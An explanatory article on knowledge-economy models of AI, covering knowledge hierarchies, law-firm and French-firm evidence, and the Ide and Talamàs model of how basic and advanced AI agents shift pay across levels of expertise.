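# Knowledge-economy models of AI: returns to expertise and the distribution of earnings

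## The question, and the economic ideas the models use

Knowledge-economy models of AI are economic models of who gains and who loses when machines can supply some of what people know. In these models, people differ in knowledge, firms organise work around those who know most, and pay depends on how hard a person's knowledge is to replace. Economists turned to them partly because the early evidence on AI seemed to conflict. In many experiments, an AI assistant helps the weakest workers most, bringing their results closer to those of stronger colleagues. Yet firms that adopt AI seem to hire fewer beginners, whereas the experiments alone would suggest more demand for them. The hiring result is less settled, since much else changed in the same years, but the models are meant to explain both findings.

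The two findings can both be true. An experiment measures what a person produces with the tool, while hiring depends on what a firm would lose without that person. A good tool can raise the person's output and still reduce the firm's loss from not having them. Basic price theory explains why.

### What one more worker adds

In a competitive labour market, a firm can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. Pay follows the value of a worker's marginal product, which is the output that one more worker adds. A table in the textbook chapter *The Theory of Labor Markets* can be adapted to a sandwich bar that sells sandwiches for $4. The first worker adds four sandwiches an hour, the second adds three because they share a counter, the third adds two and the fourth adds one. They bring in $16, $12, $8 and $4 respectively, ignoring the cost of the bread. If the going wage is $8 an hour,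 the bar hires three people, because the fourth would cost $8 and bring in only $4. OpenStax's *Key Concepts and Summary* gives the general rule that firms hire up to the point where the wage equals the value of the last worker's contribution.

All three people earn $8, including the first, whose arrival was worth $16. Average output does not set anyone's pay. Now suppose the bar buys a machine that makes most of the sandwiches and needs one person to mind it. Output per worker rises sharply, but the second and third workers add almost nothing. In his lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT labour economist David Autor (2026) tests for this by asking whether anyone would miss people who decided not to go to work today.

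### Complements and substitutes

A technology complements a worker if it raises what the worker adds, and substitutes for the worker if it lowers what they add by doing the same job. A stethoscope complements a doctor, and a laser level complements a builder. A ticket machine substitutes for the person at the ticket window.

AI tools built for the same goal can raise or lower the value of expertise. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine airlines choosing between two products for aircraft mechanics, a trade with federal certification and median US pay of $79,000 in 2024. One product guides untrained workers through the repair, so the airline no longer needs certified mechanics and their training loses value. The other takes a trained mechanic's photographs and field notes, recommends tests, fills in the paperwork and generates practice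 cases, which makes the training more valuable.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to do better in many cases as an adviser than acting alone, because an adviser can make mistakes and still be useful, whereas a tool acting alone must be nearly flawless. This argument depends on how reliable AI is at a given time, so it weakens for each task that AI learns to do dependably.

Two formulas in Autor's lecture show how much turns on the distinction. They appear here in a version with one kind of worker. Let *Y* be output, *L* the number of workers and *Q* the quantity of compute, meaning the computing power that runs AI. Suppose first that some tasks still need people, and that these make up a share α of all tasks:

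*Y* = *Q*^(1−α) × *L*^α

One more worker then adds α*Y*/*L*. If α is one half and there are 100 units each of compute and labour, output is 100 and an extra worker adds 0.5. If compute quadruples, output doubles to 200 and an extra worker adds 1, even though workers do nothing differently, because labour is now scarcer relative to compute.

Now suppose that machines can do every task, so that a worker merely saves some compute, an amount κ:

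*Y* = *Q* + κ*L*

With κ at one half, the same fourfold rise in compute triples output from 150 to 450, but an extra worker still adds 0.5, so the wage does not change. Labour complements compute in the first case and is a perfect substitute for it in the second. The models differ mainly in where they place a given group of people between these two cases.

### Why some expertise pays

Expertise here means the scarce, valued ability to do a specific task that most people cannot do without training. Autor (2024), in *Automation, New Work, & Human Expertise*, gives the example of card tricks, a rare skill that mostly doesn't qualify because few people will pay for what it achieves. Breathing doesn't qualify either, because although everyone needs to do it, everyone can.

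The standard example compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards, who have nearly the same purpose. Both make quick decisions that stop vehicles from killing people. Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* reports that median US pay in 2022 was $132,250 for controllers and $33,380 for crossing guards. Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture *Expertise* gives later figures of $137,380 and $36,370, so the ratio has stayed just under four to one. The gap reflects the expertise each job requires, not the value of the lives it protects. Controllers need years of study and apprenticeship, while most US states require no formal training for crossing guards. Most controllers could therefore fill in as crossing guards immediately, but crossing guards could not fill in as controllers.

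That one-way relation recurs throughout the models. People with more expertise can compete for the jobs of people with less, but the less expert cannot compete for the jobs of the more expert unless something reduces the expertise those jobs require. If AI does this, more people can do the expert's work, customers get more of it, and the expert's pay premium shrinks. Whether a person benefits depends on whether they already had the expertise the work used to require.

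### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, teach and store, such as a recipe or the rules for payroll tax. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down or pass on as rules. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." The usual example is riding a bicycle, which a child learns by trying and falling off and could not learn from a manual.

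For decades this limited what computers could do. Programmers had to specify each step, branch and exception in advance, so software took over rule-based work such as sums, filing and record-keeping, but not work that required judgment. Pay changed as a result. On Autor's account, computers eroded the value of clerks and skilled production workers, whose expertise lay in following procedures exactly. Computers also gave doctors, lawyers and managers easy access to information that they could use to make judgments, and graduates' earnings rose steeply.

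AI gets around the limit by learning from examples. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, describe a diagnostic program that distinguishes conditions using ten variables. No amount of data will let it discover that an eleventh variable matters, because nobody included one. A machine-learning system can find the eleventh variable by itself, but it usually cannot explain to a person what it found. The machine then holds knowledge that was never codified in the ordinary sense. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, describe such knowledge as codifiable to machines but not to humans.

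The most important change for wages is that this tacit knowledge can now be copied. Before AI, only particular people had it, and each of them had limited hours. An experienced lawyer could review one contract at a time, and the only way to get a second such lawyer was to train one. The hours of knowledgeable people were therefore the bottleneck in knowledge work, and Ide and Talamàs treat firms largely as a way to economise on those hours. Once an AI system has learned the skill, a firm can run as many copies as its compute allows.

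### The task model and its gaps

Much recent economics of automation starts from the task model. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, explain it with a shirt, which takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales to make and sell. Either people or machines can do each task. The model orders the tasks from those where people have the smallest advantage over machines to those where they have the largest. Machines do everything up to some cut-off, people do the rest, and automation moves the cut-off. This displaces labour, because people now do a smaller share of the tasks and receive a smaller share of the value. It also raises productivity, which increases demand for labour in the remaining tasks. The total wage bill is value added multiplied by labour's share, so it can fall or rise. For example, a shirt maker might produce value of 100 and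 pay 70 of it in wages. If automation cuts labour's share from 70% to 60% and value added rises to 110, the wage bill falls to 66. If value added rises to 120, the wage bill rises to 72. The worst case for labour is therefore a machine only slightly better than the workers it replaces. New tasks that people do better than machines raise labour's share.

The task model explains a good deal about factories and offices. The knowledge-economy models keep its central idea but differ from it because it leaves out two things.

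One idea is that real jobs are bundles of tasks, whereas the standard model assigns each task separately to whoever does it most cheaply. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives the example of travel receipts, which professionals file themselves rather than passing to a specialist, because only the traveller knows what each expense was for. The paper's task bundling assumption is that each person in a job must do all its non-automated tasks. Under this assumption, the same automation can have opposite effects on different people. Software that proofreads saves a professor time on a chore, but it replaces part of an editorial assistant's core skill and weakens the assistant's claim to the job.

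The other omission is the firm. A beginner who gets stuck asks someone for help, so the beginner's output depends on who is available. Ide and Talamàs object that automation models often ignore this. If AI leads the best advisers to spend their time elsewhere, a beginner's output can fall even though no machine has taken over any of the beginner's tasks, and a list of automated tasks would not show the loss.

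### Three terms from the evidence

AI exposure is an index of how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do. Suppose a chatbot alone could speed up four of a job's 20 tasks, and added software could speed up six more. The job's exposure is 20% on the narrow count, which includes only the first four tasks, or 35% if the other six count half. On the narrow count, the average occupation scored about 14% in the measure by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and colleagues (2024) that Autor and Thompson reproduce in their lecture. The index does not measure whether AI helps or replaces the worker, so a high score alone does not predict job loss, although economists often read it that way.

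Log points measure change as the difference between two natural logarithms, multiplied by 100. Autor and Thompson's paper reports that the average log hourly wage of US accounting clerks rose from 2.57 in 1980 to 2.90 in 2018, an increase of 33 log points. In constant dollars, that is a rise from $13.07 to $18.17, or 39%. Log points and percentages are nearly equal for small changes, but the gap widens as changes get larger. Log points are useful because they are symmetric. A rise of 33 log points followed by a fall of 33 returns the wage to its starting level, whereas a 39% rise followed by a 39% fall leaves it about 15% lower.

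Difference-in-differences estimates an effect without an experiment by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. If firms that adopt AI go from 100 junior staff to 90 while comparable firms without it go from 100 to 97, the estimated effect of adoption is a loss of seven junior staff, the difference between the two declines. The estimate is reliable only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

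Much of the dispute over beginners' jobs depends on that assumption. Autor's lecture includes charts by Iscenko and Millet (2026) that plot job advertisements in more and less exposed occupations alongside the US central bank's interest rate. If employers in exposed occupations also cut back harder when borrowing becomes expensive, a simple comparison will attribute some of the effect of interest rates to AI. Having no comparison group is an even worse problem. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that Polish doctors working without AI detected fewer precancerous growths after their clinics introduced it, but Autor objects that the study had no comparison clinics without AI.

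## How knowledge hierarchies set wages before AI

In a teaching hospital, a junior doctor sees each patient first and calls a senior colleague when a case is too hard. Analysts likewise take hard problems to their managers, and production-line workers take them to an engineer. Garicano (2025) argues in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* that these ranks reflect knowledge rather than power. He published the original model of such knowledge hierarchies in 2000, and Ide and Talamàs later added AI to it.

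In the 2000 model, production means solving problems. Some problems are common and others rare, and learning to solve each one takes effort. Everyone starts with the same ability. People who work alone learn the common problems and stop when the next one is too rare to be worth learning. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of the field by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), explains that a firm can do better by having a few people learn the rare problems and spend all their time answering questions, so that one expert's learning serves many colleagues.

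Production workers should learn to solve the common problems and leave the rare ones to experts. Suppose the workers knew the rare problems and the expert knew the common ones. If they swapped knowledge, the firm could solve the same problems with the same learning costs, but workers would ask for help less often. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

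The argument depends on knowledge being tacit. If every problem were labeled with who could solve it, workers could send it straight to that person. In the model, workers who can't solve a problem don't know who can. An expert has to spend time on the problem before knowing whether they can solve it, and sometimes they can't.

In this first version, everyone has the same ability, so higher pay only covers the cost of learning more, and all end up equally well off. The model therefore cannot show who gains and who loses. In *Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2004) instead let people differ in knowledge from the start.

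### What a team adds

A person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems that the person can solve alone. Knowledge is nested, so anyone with a higher *z* can solve every problem that someone with a lower *z* can. Each person has one unit of time, enough to try one problem, and a solved problem is worth 1. Someone who works alone therefore produces *z* on average.

A firm with two layers has one solver and several workers. A worker fails on a share 1 − *z* of problems and asks for help each time. Each request uses up *h* of the solver's time, the helping cost, so a worker takes up *h*(1 − *z*) of it. The solver can therefore support this many workers:

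*n*(*z*) = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

This number is the solver's span of control. A worker's problem goes unsolved only if the solver cannot solve it either, so each worker's output equals the solver's knowledge, and the team produces *n*(*z*) times that.

Suppose *h* is 1/2. A worker at 0.2 fails on 80% of problems and takes up 40% of the solver's time, so a solver at 0.9 can support 2.5 workers (for example, five workers could share two solvers). The team produces 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25. If they worked alone, the workers would produce 0.5 and the solver 0.9, for a total of 1.4.

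Most of that gain comes from the gap between the workers' knowledge of 0.2 and the solver's 0.9. If the same solver has workers at 0.8, the span of control rises to ten because these workers seldom need help. The team produces 9, but the eleven people would have produced 8.9 working alone. Teams gain most when they combine people who know a lot with people who know little, and people with middling knowledge add least.

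### Who becomes a solver, and what each person earns

In this model, firms compete for people until profits are zero, and each person takes whichever job pays most. The people who know most become solvers, because a solver applies the same knowledge to many problems. The people who know least become workers, because they have the most to gain from help.

Better workers also end up with better solvers. Suppose two solvers have knowledge 0.8 and 1.0, and there are two groups of workers, two people with knowledge 0 and four with knowledge 0.5. With *h* at 1/2, either group exactly fills one solver's time. If the better solver takes the four better workers, total output is 4 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6. If the better solver takes the other two workers instead, total output is 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0 = 5.2. A solver's knowledge adds more to output in a larger team, and a solver can support a larger team when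 its workers ask for help less often.

The pay schedule follows from what a little more knowledge is worth in each role. A solver who knows slightly more raises the output of every worker in the team, so the solver's pay rises with knowledge at a rate equal to the span of control, which is always above 1. Someone working alone gains exactly 1 for each unit of knowledge. A worker's extra knowledge is worth less than 1, because the solver would have solved many of those problems anyway, and what the firm gains is some of the solver's time. The firm uses that time to support more workers, each of whom leaves it the difference between the solver's knowledge, *m*(*z*), and the wage, *w*(*z*). The slope of the worker's wage is therefore:

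*w*′(*z*) = (*m*(*z*) − *w*(*z*)) / (1 − *z*)

Pay is therefore convex in knowledge. It rises slowly among workers, steeply among solvers, and most steeply at the top, where teams are largest.

### A worked case

Suppose *h* is 1/2 and knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that a tenth of people have knowledge between 0 and 0.1, a tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. *Offshoring in a Knowledge Economy* (Antràs, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) studies a version of the model with an exact solution that applies here.

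Call the dividing line between workers and solvers *z*\*. Workers with knowledge between 0 and *z* need *h*(*z* − *z*²/2) of solvers' time in total. The least knowledgeable solvers supply it, starting from the dividing line, which shows who works with whom:

*m*(*z*) = *z*\* + *h*(*z* − *z*²/2)

The best worker, with knowledge *z*\*, must work with the best solver, with knowledge 1. Setting *m*(*z*\*) = 1 with *h* = 1/2 gives *z*\*² − 6*z*\* + 4 = 0, so *z*\* is 3 − √5, or about 0.764. Roughly 76% of people are workers and 24% are solvers.

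The survey by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg gives the worker's wage:

*w*(*z*) = *z*\* − σ(1 − *z*) + *hz*²/2

The slope of workers' wages with respect to knowledge is σ + *hz*. The term σ is a basic price of knowledge that is the same for all workers, while *hz* grows with knowledge because better workers get better solvers. A solver whose workers have knowledge *z* earns the team's output minus their wages, which simplifies to *z* + σ/*h*. The person on the dividing line between workers and solvers must earn the same in either role, which fixes σ at about 0.407.

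The least knowledgeable person, at *z* = 0, earns about 0.36. A worker at *z* = 0.425 earns 0.58, the person on the dividing line between workers and solvers earns 0.81, and the most knowledgeable person earns 1.58. The most knowledgeable solver supports about 8.5 workers, who produce 8.5 and cost 6.9 in wages. The least knowledgeable solver supports two workers who know nothing. They produce 1.53 and cost 0.71, leaving the solver 0.81.

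Everyone earns more than they would alone. The person who knows nothing gains 0.36 and the person who knows everything gains 0.58, but the person on the dividing line gains only 0.05. Output per person is 0.69, 38% more than if everyone worked alone (0.50).

A high enough helping cost eliminates that small gain in the middle. Ide and Talamàs show that when knowledge is evenly spread and *h* is above 3/4, the people in the middle work for themselves and earn exactly *z*. When *h* is below 3/4, everyone belongs to a team.

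### Why the advice comes inside firms

The models so far assume that everyone can see how much everyone else knows. In practice, a client can't easily judge how much an adviser knows, and an adviser can't easily judge how hard a question is. Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2014), in *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*, ask whether the efficient teams can still form when knowledge is private.

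They first consider a market where people who get stuck buy one answer at a time. This market generally fails when some people, those in the middle of the knowledge range, ought to work alone. They are tempted to pose as advisers or to buy advice they should do without. A high price for advice discourages them from buying it but makes selling it attractive. Charging advisers for the right to advise discourages selling but makes buying attractive. No contract that people sign after getting stuck can prevent both.

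A contract signed beforehand can produce the efficient teams. The solver pays each worker a fixed wage, plus a bonus if the worker solves the problem alone, and keeps the rest. More knowledgeable workers get a lower fixed wage and a higher bonus. A person of middling knowledge who took a worker's contract would have to share output they could have kept by working alone. If they posed as a solver, they would bear the loss from every problem they could not solve. Fuchs and colleagues prove that this arrangement always works, and that it is the only one that does when some people should work alone.

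The contract resembles a partnership in law or consulting, where partners own the firm and associates receive a salary and a bonus. It depends on paying advisers by results, and if that is impossible, the market for advice breaks down completely, however much people could gain from it.

### What earlier information technology did to pay

Email and the telephone made it easier to ask someone for help, which in the model means a lower *h*. Databases and search made it easier to find answers oneself. *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) shows that these two changes have opposite effects on firms and different effects on pay. In its version of the model, people choose how much to learn and firms can have any number of layers.

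For the worked case, the table shows how pay changes at five levels of knowledge when communication takes less time, with *h* falling from 1/2 to 1/4.

| Knowledge *z* | Output alone | Pay, *h* = 1/2 | Pay, *h* = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.425 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 0.764 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 0.877 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.58 | 1.82 |

Each solver can now support twice as many workers of a given kind, so the economy needs fewer solvers and the dividing line between workers and solvers rises from 0.764 to 0.877. Pay becomes more equal among people who remain workers, as the gap between the worker at 0 and the one at 0.764 shrinks from 0.46 to 0.25. It becomes less equal at the top, where the person at 1 used to earn 0.50 more than the person at 0.877 and now earns 0.88 more.

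People between about 0.81 and 0.95 are worse off, even though total output rises. Slightly fewer than half of them used to be solvers and are now workers. The rest are still solvers but compete with better ones who have larger teams. The survey calls this the shadow of superstars. Its example is a world of tiny workshops, in which the best worker works for Steve Jobs and the second-best, who is almost as good, works for a less able boss, so their pay differs a lot. Once Jobs can run a large team, both work for him and their pay differs only because of their small difference in skill.

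When people choose how much to learn, easier communication also widens the gap between workers and solvers. Workers learn less because they can easily ask for help, while solvers learn more because they can use what they know more often.

Cheaper access to knowledge has the opposite effect inside the firm. Workers learn more and solve more problems themselves, so firms need fewer layers of management. Pay becomes more unequal among workers and among solvers. In the 2006 model, a unit of knowledge costs a common amount minus the learner's ability. If the common amount falls from 1.1 to 1.0, the cost falls by 11% for someone with ability 0.2 and by 33% for someone with ability 0.8. The pay gap between workers and solvers could widen or narrow.

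The survey uses cheaper communication to explain why, from 1986, the gap between the middle and the bottom of the US wage distribution narrowed slightly while the gap between the top and the middle widened a lot. A general rise in the price of skill would have widened both gaps. The task model's explanation is that computers took over routine work that happened to be in the middle of the pay scale. The survey treats the two explanations as compatible, but objects that the task model has to assume that the losers are in the middle, whereas in a hierarchy this follows from who works with whom. Both explanations fit the same national figures, so choosing between them requires evidence from inside firms.

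Offshoring is another way for solvers to get more workers. In the model of Antràs and colleagues, firms in a rich country can form teams with workers in a poorer one. Pay becomes less equal among the rich country's managers, but it can become more equal among its workers if communication is easy enough. Inequality among workers rises in the poorer country because the best of them get better managers than they could find at home.

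### Tests on law firms

Law offices suit the model well because partners and associates correspond closely to solvers and workers. Garicano and the economist Thomas Hubbard used the 1992 US Census of Services, which covered the whole industry and had a special questionnaire for law firms. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report in their survey that lawyers who worked with more associates per partner earned more than others of the same rank. Associates earned more in offices where partners earned more, as expected if better workers join better solvers. Lawyers practising alone earned more than associates and less than partners in large firms, as the model predicts for people who work for themselves. In very large cities some associates earned more than independent lawyers, perhaps because firms there have a middle layer.

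The match between associates' and partners' pay is weaker evidence than it looks, because an office with rich clients may pay everyone well regardless of their skill.

In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard (2007) fitted a model to the lawyers' earnings to estimate what would happen if lawyers in the same office stopped dividing work by difficulty. They estimated that hierarchy raised production by at least 30%. It also raised the ratio of earnings at the 95th percentile to median earnings from 3.7 to 4.8, mostly by raising the pay of the very best-paid lawyers in business work and litigation. They call these effects "substantial but not dramatic". Lawyers' problems are varied and their solutions are usually tailored, which limits how widely one partner can apply their knowledge. The comparison is with a hypothetical industry, so the accuracy of the figures depends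 on the model.

Garicano and Hubbard (2018), in *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, compared law offices in 1977 and 1992, a period when inequality among lawyers grew substantially. They estimated that coordination costs fell over the period, and the ratio of partners to associates changed as expected if those costs fell. An earlier version (Garicano and Hubbard, 2009) suggests that the new ways of organising work explain rising inequality mainly among lawyers near the top, and explain less of the gap between those lawyers and everyone else.

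### Tests on other firms

Nicholas Bloom, Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen (2014) tested whether the two kinds of technology have opposite effects on who makes decisions. Plant managers should decide more when they can look things up easily, and head office should decide more when it is easy to ask. They combined a survey of management practices with data on the technology that about 1,000 firms used, and the results fit both predictions. In firms with computer networks, decisions had moved up from workers to plant managers and from plant managers to the centre. Firms with planning software or computer-aided design and manufacturing left more decisions to people lower down. They do not claim that the technology caused these differences, and firms that want central control may simply buy more networks.

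The largest test, by Lorenzo Caliendo, Ferdinando Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), uses 553,125 yearly observations of French manufacturing firms from 2002 to 2007. They sorted employees into up to four layers by occupation and used pay to measure knowledge. The version of the model in which people choose what to learn predicts that a firm that grows a lot will add a layer of experts, because this costs less than teaching everyone more. People in the layers below then need less knowledge and earn less. A firm that grows only a little keeps the same layers, so it has to teach everyone more and pay them more.

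Average hourly pay, in 2005 euros, follows that pattern across firms:

| Layers in the firm | Bottom layer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.17 | | | |
| 2 | 18.15 | 30.89 | | |
| 3 | 16.91 | 25.81 | 57.43 | |
| 4 | 16.90 | 24.79 | 43.60 | 87.66 |

Workers in the bottom layer earn €27.17 an hour in firms with a single layer and €16.90 in firms with four. Firms differ in many other ways, so Caliendo and colleagues also tracked the same firms over time. When a firm added a layer, average pay fell in every layer it already had, but when it grew without adding one, average pay rose. Studies of Swedish, Danish and Portuguese firms have replicated many of these results.

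The prediction could easily have failed, since one might expect a growing firm to pay all its staff more. But the figures are averages for each layer, so if a firm adds managers and hires lower-paid beginners under them, average pay at the bottom will fall even if nobody takes a cut. The results are therefore better evidence of how firms organise knowledge than of what happens to any one employee's wage.

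## AI agents that can do the work themselves

Ide and Talamàs (*Journal of Political Economy*, December 2025) keep the hierarchies described so far and add a technology that turns compute into AI agents. One unit of compute runs one agent. Every agent has the same knowledge, *z*<sub>AI</sub>, which is less than 1, so the most knowledgeable people can solve some problems that AI cannot. In the main version, AI is autonomous, meaning an agent can do anything a person with the same knowledge can do, as a worker or as a solver.

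All AI agents have the same knowledge because firms can rent computing hardware on demand and run any model on it. If two models need similar amounts of compute, every firm runs the better one. AI therefore adds a very large number of agents with identical knowledge, whereas immigration and offshoring add either a small group of similar people or a large group of people who know different things.

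Ide and Talamàs cite Klarna as one example of AI as a co-worker. The payments company used OpenAI's models to do the work of more than 700 customer service agents. Most AI products are less autonomous. For example, Harvey, a legal AI tool, reviews documents and analyses contracts but cannot meet clients or argue in court. Ide and Talamàs therefore treat full autonomy as one extreme and AI that can only advise as the other, and they expect the real effects to lie in between.

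### Five kinds of firm and the price of an agent

Before AI, a firm was either a person working alone or a human solver with human workers. AI adds three more kinds:

- an agent working alone
- a human solver with AI workers
- an AI solver with human workers

No firm uses AI in both roles, because an AI solver could not solve anything that had defeated an AI worker.

The model assumes that compute is abundant compared with human time, so there are more agents than people can work with. The leftover agents work alone and each produces *z*<sub>AI</sub> on average, so every agent rents for *z*<sub>AI</sub>. If the rent were lower, firms could profit by renting agents to work alone, and competition for agents would push the rent up. If it were higher, nobody would run an agent alone.

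The rent determines what people earn when they work with AI. A solver with knowledge *z* who supports AI workers has a team of *n*(*z*<sub>AI</sub>). Each agent produces *z* with the solver's help and costs *z*<sub>AI</sub>, so the solver earns:

*w*\*(*z*) = *n*(*z*<sub>AI</sub>) × (*z* − *z*<sub>AI</sub>)

A worker with an AI solver produces *z*<sub>AI</sub> and shares the cost of the solver with the rest of the team:

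*w*\*(*z*) = *z*<sub>AI</sub> × (1 − 1/*n*(*z*))

People in all-human teams split their output much as they did before AI. The asterisk marks pay after AI arrives.

As before AI, the least knowledgeable people become workers and the most knowledgeable become solvers. Those who work alone, including AI, fall in between, so human workers know at most as much as the AI and human solvers know at least as much.

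### Basic AI: more solvers, and worse ones for human workers

AI is basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before it arrived. In the worked case from the previous section, where *h* is 1/2, the dividing line between workers and solvers was 0.764, so AI agents with knowledge 0.425 are basic.

The most knowledgeable solvers now earn more by supporting AI workers, which are plentiful and cost 0.425 each, whereas a person with the same knowledge used to cost 0.58. The remaining human workers still need help, and they now get it from people who know less than any solver did before.

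How much less follows from the prices. Call the knowledge of the least knowledgeable solver *s*. People just below *s* work alone and earn what they produce, so this solver also earns *s*. Moving up from there, a solver whose workers have knowledge *z* earns *s* + *z*. Subtracting the worker's part of the solver's pay from what the worker produces gives the worker's wage:

*w*\*(*z*) = *s*(1 − *h*(1 − *z*)) + *hz*²/2

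The best human worker knows as much as the AI, so they can't earn more than it costs to rent an AI agent. If the wage at *z* = 0.425 is 0.425, *s* is about 0.533.

The solvers of human problems now have knowledge between 0.533 and 0.700, down from between 0.764 and 1. The table shows how many people end up in each role, both for this AI and for the more capable one discussed below.

| Role | No AI | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) |
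|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with a human solver | 76.4% | 42.5% | 50.5% |
| Worker with an AI solver | – | 0% | 34.5% |
| Working alone | 0% | 10.8% | 0% |
| Solver for human workers | 23.6% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Solver for AI workers | – | 30.0% | 4.8% |

Basic AI moves people from routine work to problem solving, raising the share who are solvers from 24% to 47%. Many of those who move earn more. For example, someone with knowledge 0.7 earns 0.76 as a worker without AI and 0.96 as a solver with it.

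Those who remain workers lose out. They all have less knowledgeable solvers, so every one of them produces less than before.

### Why pay falls at the bottom and rises at the top

Ide and Talamàs split the change in pay into two parts. The match effect comes from working with someone more or less knowledgeable than before. The share effect comes from keeping a larger or smaller part of what the team produces.

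Basic AI cuts the pay of the person who knows nothing by a quarter, from 0.36 to 0.27, because it matches them with a less knowledgeable solver. The solver's knowledge falls from 0.764 to 0.533, and the person's output falls by the same amount. The person's share of that output rises only from 47% to 50%, which is too little to make up for the drop. The share rises because the old solver earned 0.81, more than the 0.764 they could have produced alone, while the new solver earns exactly what they could produce alone.

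For the most knowledgeable solver, the share effect outweighs the worse match. This person used to support about 8.5 workers with knowledge 0.764, and now supports about 3.5 AI agents with knowledge 0.425, which need help far more often. But each worker produced 1 and cost 0.81, leaving the solver 0.19, whereas each agent produces 1 and costs 0.425, leaving 0.575. The solver's pay rises from 1.58 to 2.00.

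Ide and Talamàs prove that the most knowledgeable people always gain from AI if *h* is low enough for everyone to belong to a team before AI. Solvers then have large teams, so even a small drop in the cost of each worker adds up.

| Knowledge *z* | No AI | Basic AI (0.425) | Advanced AI (0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.425 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.764 | 0.81 | 1.18 | 0.79 |
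| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With basic AI, the three in five people whose knowledge is below about 0.61 earn less than before, and everyone above that level earns more. Average pay still rises by about 10%, from 0.69 to 0.76. Average pay has to rise with any autonomous AI because the old human teams are still possible. If total wages had fallen, a firm could hire those teams at the new wages and make a profit, which competition rules out.

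In this model, only the top 30% work with AI. The losses reach everyone else through the market, as the best solvers leave and the price of routine work falls. A difference-in-differences comparison of firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would understate the harm, because it treats the non-adopters as unaffected when they employ most of the people who lose.

### Advanced AI: cheap advice, and competition for middling experts

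AI is advanced if it knows as much as someone who was a solver before it arrived. At 0.85, an agent is worth asking for help. The two workers who share an AI solver, if they know nothing themselves, each produce 0.85 and pay half of its rent of 0.85, so each earns 0.425. (The table rounds this to 0.43.)

Only people with knowledge below about 0.345 use an AI solver. AI is the least knowledgeable solver in the economy, and more knowledgeable workers get more knowledgeable solvers, so those between 0.345 and 0.85 take their questions to human solvers. The top 5% support AI workers.

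The reorganisation is the opposite of the one under basic AI. Solvers fall from 24% of people to 15%, because those who know between 0.764 and 0.85 become workers. They lose the most, since their expertise was scarce and a firm can now rent it for 0.85.

The person who knows nothing gains from both effects, since the AI knows more than their old solver and they keep half of their output instead of 47%. The effects conflict for workers above about 0.19, who now have a less knowledgeable solver. The worker at 0.425, for example, used to have a solver at 0.93 and now has one at 0.87. But this worker's contribution to the solver's pay drops from 0.36 to 0.27, so their own pay rises from 0.58 to 0.61.

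Overall, people below about 0.63 or above 0.95 gain, and those in between lose. The average rises about 3%, to 0.71, less than with basic AI.

The most knowledgeable person earns 2.00 in both cases. A more knowledgeable agent needs help less often, so one solver can support more agents (about 13 at a knowledge level of 0.85, versus 3.5 at 0.425), but each agent's rent is higher, so the solver keeps less per agent. For a solver who knows everything, these two effects cancel exactly, and the solver earns 1/*h* at any level of AI knowledge short of complete knowledge.

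### Who loses in general

The person whose knowledge equals the AI's always earns less after AI arrives. When everyone belongs to a team before AI, everyone earns more than they could produce alone, because they are hard to replace. Once a firm can rent a perfect substitute at *z*<sub>AI</sub>, it won't pay a person more than that, so the person loses all of that extra. The loss is 0.15 for a person with knowledge 0.425 and about 0.15 for a person with knowledge 0.85, but it would be only 0.05 for someone on the old dividing line.

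People with knowledge similar to the AI's are close substitutes for it, so they tend to lose. Any winners are at the two ends of the range of knowledge, because people far below the AI can use its advice and people far above it can use its labour. Ide and Talamàs prove that there are always winners at the top, but there are winners at the bottom only if the AI knows enough.

In the worked case, the threshold is about 0.71, just below the dividing line between workers and solvers. An AI at 0.2 would cut the pay of the person who knows nothing from 0.36 to 0.16, a much bigger cut than an AI at 0.425 makes. So the least knowledgeable people lose the most from an AI that is barely competent. It adds many cheap workers to the market but gives no useful advice, and as it improves, the new solvers who replace the old ones become more knowledgeable too. This seems to be the least intuitive result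 in the model, and it means that whether autonomous AI hurts the people at the bottom depends on how good the AI is.

Whether an AI counts as basic also depends on the economy. In the previous section, halving the helping cost to 1/4 raised the dividing line between basic and advanced AI from 0.764 to 0.877. An AI at 0.85 would be advanced at the original cost but basic at the lower one. Ide and Talamàs suggest that the same system could therefore push people towards problem solving in rich countries, where communication is better and people know more, and towards routine work in poorer ones.

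Pay is only part of income in the model, because the owners of compute receive the rent. With basic AI in the worked case, people work with roughly one agent each on average. If the economy had three agents per person, about two thirds of the agents would work alone, and the owners of compute would receive 1.28 per person, compared with 0.76 in wages. The model does not specify who the owners are. If a few people own most of the compute, total income is far more unequal than pay.

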